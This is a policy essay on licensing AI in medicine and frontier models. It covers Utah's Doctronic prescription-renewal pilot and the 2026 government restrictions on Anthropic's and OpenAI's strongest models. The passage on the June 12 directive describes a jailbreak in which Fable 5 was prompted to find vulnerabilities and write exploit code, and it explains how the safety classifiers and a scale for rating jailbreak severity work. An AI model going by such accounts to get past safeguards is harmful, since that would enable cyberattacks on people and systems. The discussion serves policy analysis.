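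Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out the evidence Emanuel and his co-authors cite. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that combining humans and AI improved results when the humans were better on their own, but produced worse results than AI alone when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. One likely reason is that people, especially experts, tend to override an algorithm even after hearing that it is more accurate. Doctors may also lose skills they no longer practice, as researchers have found among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies.

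The evidence that AI has overtaken doctors is more uneven. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system was right about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, but the doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A 2023 randomized trial is stronger evidence for autonomy because it involved real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. This result supports a license for adjusting insulin, but it is little evidence of how well AI would handle other problems, such as chest pain.

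Wachter, who had written the licensing proposal with Emanuel and Bergman four months earlier, disagreed with the new article. He accepted that AI often beats doctors when it starts with curated facts, but doubted that it could get those facts from patients, who often don't know which ones matter. He cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it read a written summary.

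*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler. They objected that participants in the Oxford study were relaying someone else's symptoms, and that one described the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache". They cited Google's AMIE system, which expert physicians rated favorably for drawing out patients' complaints in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for doctors. But AMIE's patients were actors, so they too were describing illnesses they did not have.

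Their better evidence is a study of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients online and recommended treatment. The doctors who then saw the patients made worse recommendations than the AI, even though they had access to its recommendations. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI needs curated facts. It is less clear evidence that supervision does harm, because the doctors may not have read what the AI recommended.

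Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, had a different objection. Many of the studies measure steps such as choosing tests or following guidelines, and doing these better doesn't always make patients healthier. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he cites a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics where an AI assistant improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed. The trial tested clinicians using AI, not AI alone, but it shows why a regulator should ask for evidence on patients' health before letting AI work without a doctor. Emanuel concedes that few of the studies took place in real clinics, and blames this partly on the lack of rules for approval, liability and payment (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*).

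Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, would keep a human in charge however accurate AI becomes. They accept that it increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that only a human can weigh a patient's circumstances, accept a risk and take responsibility for the outcome (UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). This is a good reason to have someone answerable for Ruth's treatment, but that person might not have to approve every dose.

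Approving every dose may also be unfair to the doctor. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recounts how Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, raised the case of a doctor who has seen the AI be right 20 times, trusts it the next time and gets sued. The AMA's chief executive says that physicians "have to be in the loop". *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the association also called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. If lawmakers agree to both, they will need to decide what the doctor is responsible for.

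A supervised residency could help settle the dispute for each task. Reviewers would need to record the AI's recommendation before the doctor saw it, then the doctor's final decision and what happened to the patient. The state could then estimate how many errors the doctors corrected and how many they introduced. It might find, for example, that supervision helps with chest pain but not with insulin.

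## What has Utah's trial of AI prescribing shown?

Utah's trial resembles the supervised residency in the licensing proposals. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a telehealth company, would test an AI system that renews prescriptions. Seven months after the launch, a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. So far the trial has shown that Doctronic's doctors usually agree with its AI, but not whether patients are healthier.

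### What Doctronic may do

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox that can waive state rules for companies whose AI products conflict with them. The agency that regulates the field must also approve each waiver, and in this trial that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all three parties had signed in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

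The AI may renew a prescription that a licensed clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs, from vitamins and antihistamines to antidepressants and blood thinners.

To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. The patient then answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it is working, side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent lab tests. If the system finds no problem, it recommends the renewal. Otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor's review.

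Ruth, the invented patient with high blood pressure, could ask Doctronic for more of her current drug but not for a different one. The AI should refer her to a doctor if it learns that the drug isn't working well enough.

The licensing division let the AI handle these renewals without a medical license by promising not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice. Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time. The division also promised not to discipline a doctor whose only role in a renewal is being the named prescriber, yet the office calls that doctor an "accountable practitioner" in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Patients can still sue if a renewal harms them, but the state has given up much of its own power over that doctor.

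### The three phases

The agreement gradually reduces the amount of human review:

- Phase 1 covers the first 250 patients. A Utah doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- Phase 2 covers the next 1,000 patients. The AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and doctors review all of its decisions afterwards.
- Phase 3 covers everyone after that. Doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

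The agreement requires a review of every case in phase 2 and of only a sample in phase 3. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes phase 2 as a check on 10% of cases.

The move to phase 2 is the most important step, because in that phase a patient may take the drug for several days before a doctor reads the case.

The state has since made phase 1 longer. Each group of drugs now moves to phase 2 separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and only with the office's approval. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health. If those are the groups, phase 1 will need at least 2,250 prescriptions (9 × 250). Assessing each group separately is sensible, since a good record with allergy tablets is little evidence about blood thinners. However, the new rule counts prescriptions instead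 of patients, and one patient may renew several drugs.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but it does not set a score that the AI must reach.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state released results from the trial's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The first doctor to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information about the rest, which a second doctor then reviewed. Overall, at least one doctor found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate.

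The reported results give percentages but not the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The table applies those percentages to a hypothetical 1,000 requests.

| Step | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 720 |
| First doctor agrees | 655 |
| First doctor wants more information | 65 |
| Second doctor accepts the renewal anyway | 43 |
| Neither doctor accepts the renewal | 22 |
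| AI refers the patient to a doctor | 280 |
| Doctor agrees with the referral | 193 |
| Doctor finds the referral too cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure is generous because a renewal counts as appropriate if either doctor accepts it, which means the second review could only raise the total. If both doctors had needed to accept each renewal, the figure would have been at most 91%.

In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, officials reported that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. This comparison would be useful because two careful doctors can disagree about a renewal. But measuring it properly would require two doctors to judge the same ordinary cases independently, and second opinions on disputed cases alone can't provide that. The office now expects companies to publish such a comparison every quarter, according to its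 *Regulatory Relief Process*.

Doctors agreed with 69% of the referrals and thought the other 31% were too cautious. The office welcomed this caution in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the AI to approve more renewals. That would save some patients an unnecessary delay, but the AI could miss some necessary referrals, so the doctors would need to check the new version.

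Before these results, the state had said that the AI matched human doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). Doctronic's proposal cites a similar figure from a study of 500 urgent care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's founders co-wrote that study, and it did not test renewals, so the first doctors' 91% is better evidence about what the AI does in Utah.

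About three months after the launch, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in the reported disagreements as minor to moderate at most. An outside security test found potential weaknesses that hostile users might exploit, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

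### What agreement leaves out

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. They may have been honest, but the company wants to move to phase 2, and high agreement helps it do that. The state has started an independent evaluation, which should reduce this problem.

A harder problem is that the doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient on a blood thinner has noticed signs of bleeding, and the AI doesn't ask about them. The doctor sees no mention of bleeding in the record and approves the renewal. The case then counts as an agreement between the doctor and the AI, although both missed the danger. An independent doctor who reads the same record would probably miss it too.

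Doctors may also defer to the AI, a tendency known as automation bias. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, warned about this in a letter to Utah's medical board. When the AI recommends renewing a familiar drug, it is easy for the reviewer to agree. A better test would have some doctors question patients themselves, without seeing the AI's recommendation.

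Even perfect agreement would not show that patients benefit. The main hope is that easier renewals will stop people from running out of their drugs. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), the state promised to track adherence, safety and costs. But the office scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases, and after three months it had only anecdotes, such as praise for the 24-hour service and its choice of languages.

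The benefit could be large. Officials cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their drugs as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions, including their cost. Faster renewals would help with only part of that. To measure the effect, the state would need to compare Doctronic's patients with similar people who renew their prescriptions in the usual way, because those who choose an AI service may be younger, healthier or more organized than others.

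### The medical board's call for suspension

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. On April 20, 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the program immediately. They argued that each renewal requires a new clinical decision, because a patient may need a different dose or may have started another drug that interacts with the first (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Without that decision, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

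The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory and objected that it had acted outside a public meeting.

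Human review is a good reason not to suspend phase 1, but it doesn't justify phases 2 and 3, in which the AI would renew prescriptions before any doctor looked at the case. The board was also right to complain about how it learned of the trial, because its members know which renewals tend to go wrong, though they may know little about language models. The state later set up a joint working group with the board, which now comments on new proposals.

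The American College of Physicians took a more moderate position in June, urging the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe and effective. It wanted to know how often the AI missed significant problems or wrongly approved or denied renewals, and whether it did worse for some groups of patients. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, supported the board's call for suspension.

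Supporters think the trial could also improve ordinary renewals. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) argued that the trial would show which steps protect patients and which only add delay. Phase 1 can't fully show this because it keeps the doctor's approval. Phase 2 could, but patients might be harmed if that approval turned out to be necessary.

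### Health records and liability

Surescripts can show that a patient has been collecting a drug, but it doesn't reliably include lab results, blood pressure readings or new diagnoses. A doctor who knew a patient had recently developed kidney disease might stop a drug that the pharmacy database still lists as current. In a May 6 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain the patient's full health record.

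The office argued that ordinary renewals often happen without a full review of the patient's records. Doctors covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests after a brief look, and telehealth doctors often have no earlier records. Utah pharmacists may give some emergency refills without a prescriber's approval. These comparisons are fair and suggest that the medical board was describing better care than many patients get. But an emergency doctor without records can at least examine the patient, and the office conceded that records matter most for chronic disease, which most of Doctronic's patients have.

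A strict requirement would exclude some of the people the pilot is supposed to help, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit, and ask those who decline why. It thought a strict requirement would add little safety, partly because doctors reviewed every renewal in phase 1. Doctors won't review every renewal in phase 2, so the office should reconsider the requirement before that phase begins.

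It also relied on the claim that the drug list excluded drugs that need routine lab monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum it proposed requiring recent lab results for apixaban (a blood thinner) and chlorthalidone (a blood pressure drug), both on the list. Patients on blood thinners would also have to answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a doctor after about 90 days. The state has since removed flecainide (a heart rhythm drug) and butalbital (a headache drug) from the list.

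Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted Doctronic to delete the malpractice waiver and lift the damages limit for renewals. It now says that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance covering AI or insure themselves.

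The doctor who first prescribed a drug may never learn that the AI renewed it. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that Doctronic leaves patients to inform their doctors, though it sends the renewal to Surescripts. A doctor who had planned to stop the drug at the next appointment might not realize that the patient could get more without coming in.

### State practice law and federal device law

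Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. The agreement leaves Doctronic subject to federal law and responsible for getting any federal permits it needs.

Doctronic's executives consider its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. State and federal law can both apply to the same treatment. For example, a state licenses the doctor who treats diabetes, while the FDA regulates the glucose monitor. The dispute is about whether an AI that renews prescriptions is like the doctor, the monitor, or both.

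*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) argues that the system is a device under FDA guidance. Federal law exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions. Doctronic could more easily claim that exemption in phase 1, when a doctor approves each renewal, than in phase 2, when the AI acts first. A bill in Congress would let AI prescribe, but only with a state's approval. Bressman takes the bill as a sign that the law is at least unsettled, although legislators sometimes propose bills to confirm what is already legal.

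Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The FDA's inaction lets the trial continue but does not settle whether the system is a medical device, and the agency could change its mind.

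It also leaves Utah to judge the product largely by itself. Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules for AI too, so a company could face a different standard in each state. Utah's slides for the medical board include an option in which the FDA would evaluate an AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then handle enforcement. This is close to the licensing scheme that Bressman and his colleagues proposed in 2025, but the FDA would have to agree to take part.

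### New pilots and stricter pass marks

Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October 2026 Utah had also approved pilots by Legion Health, August AI and Nolla Health, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Legion and August AI renew existing prescriptions. Utah allows Nolla's AI to diagnose mild acne in adults and write a first prescription for it. It allows another company, Expect Fitness, to assess patients and deliver physical therapy exercises.

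Nolla's AI has wider powers, but it may prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin and clindamycin. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. Legion's AI is limited to maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety, and must refer patients who show signs of mania or suicidal thoughts, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's notes on that pilot.

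Bressman also objects that Utah lets companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and study performance only after launch. The office denies that companies set their own standards. It says they may propose benchmarks, but the state must approve them with advice from clinicians. The table compares the results required in three of the agreements.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
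|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe for it |
| Review before the prescription goes out | One doctor; originally for 250 patients, now for 250 prescriptions per drug group | One doctor, for 250 requests | Two doctors, for hundreds of cases |
| Agreement needed to move on | No figure in the original agreement | Over 98% | At least 95%, with no missed safety stops |
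| Next stage | Doctors review every decision for 1,000 patients afterwards | Doctors review 1,000 requests afterwards; over 99% agreement needed | Doctors review cases weekly |
| Long-term review | 5% to 10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |

Bressman's criticism fits the Doctronic agreement best, because its benchmark has no pass mark and the company could hardly fail it. Utah has improved on this in the later agreements. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of both Legion's and Nolla's standards, and even its 97% would be too low for Legion's. This comparison is rough, because the agreements may count disagreements differently.

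Nolla must also report any severe injury or critical failure in its pilot within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every case. Doctronic's original agreement lets the office end the pilot or demand a plan to fix a problem, but no event automatically brings back full review.

Outside evaluators approved by the office will examine new proposals before the state accepts them. The state will need the help because it has asked the medical board to assess about 40 more proposals. An evaluator could find a weakness that doctors who see only finished cases would miss, especially if the evaluator can question the AI directly.

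Doctronic was still in phase 1 at the latest report, about seven months after the launch. No case count has been published, so it is unclear whether the company had too few patients or the state was holding it back. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026. The office can extend it but, according to its published answers, still has to decide whether to do so. If the pilot continues under the current rules, Doctronic's AI could start renewing allergy tablets by itself while a doctor still approves every blood thinner renewal.

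## What happened when access to the strongest models was restricted?

Utah limits Doctronic's AI to one task. In 2026, limits on the strongest general-purpose models mostly governed who could use them, because a model that can find security flaws in almost any software has no single task that a license could specify. The table lists four limits that Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government tried between April and July.

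| Start | Models | Who set the limit | Who could use them | What the developer had to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | About 50 organizations | The customer's organization |
| June 12 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Anyone except unlicensed foreign nationals; in practice, nobody | Each user's nationality |
| June 26 | Claude Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Organizations on a government list, and Anthropic's own foreign staff | The customer's organization |
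| June 26 | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | About 20 companies | The customer's organization |

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic did not sell Mythos Preview to the public because it expected such a model to make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. The company started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and others for defensive security work, according to Fortune (2026). Roughly 40 more organizations that build or maintain critical software could use it to scan their own systems and open-source code.

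Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, because attackers can use the same skill to find flaws. By June 2 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations to the program, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

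On June 9 Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners got it. Anthropic was in effect running two limited licenses. One admitted almost any user but blocked some requests, and the other allowed more requests from a few users Anthropic had vetted.

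### The June 12 directive

Three days after the launch, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license from his department. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. A Bloomberg report on the letter, carried by News Times (2026), describes threats of criminal and civil penalties.

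Lutnick relied on export control laws, which let the government restrict civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Under these laws, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", so the order could also apply to foreigners in California.

The letter contained no explanation of the danger. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government was worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

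Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could repeat the test. If the result is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new.

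The administration says that Amazon raised concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). If that is true, it would be a reason to put pressure on Anthropic even if this jailbreak was minor, because the next one might be serious.

### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended both models for all users because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An account usually comes with an email address, a payment card and a rough location, none of which establishes citizenship. An Indian engineer in Ohio and her American colleague may share an office network and a company subscription.

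Anthropic faced criminal penalties for giving access to someone who was prohibited from having it, but not for denying access to someone who was allowed it, so it had a strong incentive to block too many people. As a result, American customers lost access to models that the government had not forbidden them to use.

Successful limits tend to depend on something the operator can observe, such as breath alcohol or a car's position. Given a few weeks, Anthropic could perhaps have checked nationality by asking for passports, but it would have had to collect them from an enormous number of people while the supposed danger continued.

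The shutdown also affected products built on these models. If the invented bookkeeping agent had used Fable 5, it would have stopped working that Friday evening. Switching it to another model would have ended its license, so such a license should name a tested fallback model.

### How access returned

On June 26 Lutnick replaced the nationality test with a list of organizations. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations named in an annex to his letter, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Anthropic could enforce this limit because it knows which organization holds an account, and employers know who works for them. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

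Fable 5 stayed offline for a few more days, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That order makes sense if the government trusted the listed organizations more than it trusted the safeguards.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic commits to giving government testers early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It also promises to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

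Those commitments bind the company, but its users mainly noticed a new classifier. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter unlocks only those requests, and an attacker needs a better one to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic distinguishes these minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behavior, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. It classed the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported so far as minor.

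The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to the older Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. This creates another difficulty for the bookkeeping license, because if the agent asked for help with a faulty bank connection, a model that nobody had assessed for the job might answer.

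Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have also begun to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

Anthropic's evidence suggests that the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale would help a regulator decide when to act and help companies predict what the regulator would do. However, the companies writing this scale would also be judged by it.

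Anthropic has kept separate public and restricted versions. On September 1, it released Fable 5.1 to the public and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### The GPT-5.6 preview

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. OpenAI had been planning to release the model to everyone. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

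OpenAI's preview of GPT‑5.6 began on June 26 with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government which companies were taking part. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. Approval gives officials a say in who gets access, a choice that would remain with the company if it only had to report its customers.

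GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, and OpenAI restricted access to all of them. It described the mid-sized model, Terra, as competitive with GPT-5.5, which the public could already use. Restricting Terra would therefore have added little protection, unless it was better at hacking than its general ability suggested. There was some reason to worry about this, because all three sizes did much better on a hacking benchmark when given more time to reason. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the largest model, Sol, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack on its own.

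OpenAI used the preview partly to find out whether its safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. Some safeguards pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. Others look for suspicious patterns across an account, because a single request from a defender can look just like one from an attacker. The twenty chosen companies can show whether these checks get in the way of their work, but they are a poor test of whether the checks stop criminals, since government-approved companies are among the least likely to attack anyone.

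The company accepted the limit as the "strongest path" to a wider release within weeks, but objected to making it permanent. It argued that a government access process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The restriction had lasted about twelve days, much less than Doctronic has spent in the first phase of its trial.

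### The executive order and the framework

On June 2, ten days before the directive to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

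The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. This resembles a graduated license, with access going first to the government, then to trusted partners and finally to the public. But the order sets no test for moving from partners to the public and no limit on how long the partner stage may last.

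Section 3(c) of the order states that the section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the later restrictions a stark contradiction of that promise. The restrictions may not contradict it in a narrow legal sense, because the disclaimer covers only what that section authorizes, and Lutnick used export control law. Developers could take little reassurance from this distinction, since Anthropic's models still went offline.

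On August 3 the White House said it had finished the framework on time. It would not disclose the contents, and both the benchmarks and the threshold are classified, according to The Next Web. Several large companies went to Washington the next day to review a draft, and Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish it.

Keeping an AI review framework secret favors the large companies that have read it, because a small developer can't easily design a model to meet rules it has never seen. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview of the framework largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition from the left and right asked for the framework to be published.

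On September 30 the White House announced another agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States was sticking with self-regulation. Because the agreement is only morally binding, regulators cannot enforce it in court.

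The framework was still unpublished as of the latest report, on October 13. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic unanswered questions, such as which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Licensing without published rules

Critics with quite different politics have said these arrangements amount to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had created an involuntary approval system, and that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". It added that the administration itself did not seem to know what would make it comfortable with the release of a model as capable as Mythos.

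OpenAI called its own limited launch voluntary (Fortune, 2026). The Center for American Progress doubts that the word means much after Anthropic lost its two best models on a Friday evening. A company that has just seen this happen to a competitor will think hard before refusing a request from the same government.

The Center also worries that secret rules could allow favoritism. It says officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other, or delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. The Center has no evidence that either has happened, but the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, which makes it harder to assume good faith.

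A company that thinks it has been treated unfairly also cannot sue under the executive order, which states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for legislation, partly because a president can undo a predecessor's executive measures as easily as they were made.

The government had reasons to act quickly. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If a jailbreak had given Fable 5's users the same ability, attackers could have used it while the government consulted, and nobody can recall an exploit once it has spread. A public explanation might have taught more people the jailbreak technique. There is also a case for keeping the benchmark secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just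 below the threshold.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have treated Mythos similarly. An emergency may justify some secrecy, such as hiding a jailbreak or test questions. But officials can publish, without helping attackers, who makes the decision, how long a restriction lasts and how to challenge it. When California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways, for example, the company knew how to challenge the ban and what would end it.

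Anthropic thinks the government should be able to stop an unsafe release, but through a transparent process set by law and based on technical facts. It warned that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing new ones, because no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. This is a good argument against recalling a model over any jailbreak, but a weaker one against recalling it only when a jailbreak is severe enough. Anthropic itself has since proposed that developers use severity to guide how they respond.

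### Conditions, or only a veto

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for frontier models, none of which had become law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place, including those on reporting and audits. They differ in how much more the government could do than approve or block a model.

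Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, which leaves blocking models as the government's main tool. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. An agency that can withhold approval can usually bargain for conditions, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June, but companies are better protected if the law specifies which conditions the agency may demand.

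The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to giving the government an explicit power to set conditions. It would let the government require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow, and would put government evaluators inside AI companies. But a limit on growth applies to how a company develops its models. It would not restrict a finished model to certain users or tasks, which is what Project Glasswing did.

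Anthropic itself has asked for a power to block models. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch "temporarily restrict" a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. That wording could include partial limits, and there is a good case for them. A regulator that could only allow or block Fable 5 would have had to choose between tolerating the jailbreak and taking the model away from every user. With a power to set conditions, it could have ordered Anthropic to block the affected type of coding request for two weeks while the company trained a better classifier, and users such as bookkeepers could have kept using the model.

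A power to set conditions is also easier to abuse than a veto, because outsiders notice when a model disappears but may not notice a change in what it will discuss. The Center fears that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's political content in return for approval. Congress could reduce this risk by listing the permitted conditions, such as named users, required filters and an end date, and by requiring the regulator to publish each one it imposes. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. Until Congress passes a law, the government can still use export controls as it did on June 12.

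## Can software keep an AI agent within its permissions?

An accounting firm could write limits into its bookkeeping agent's instructions, but these work only if the model follows them. The firm could instead leave the agent without the means to break the limits. This is closer to an ignition interlock, which can keep a car from starting regardless of what the driver has promised.

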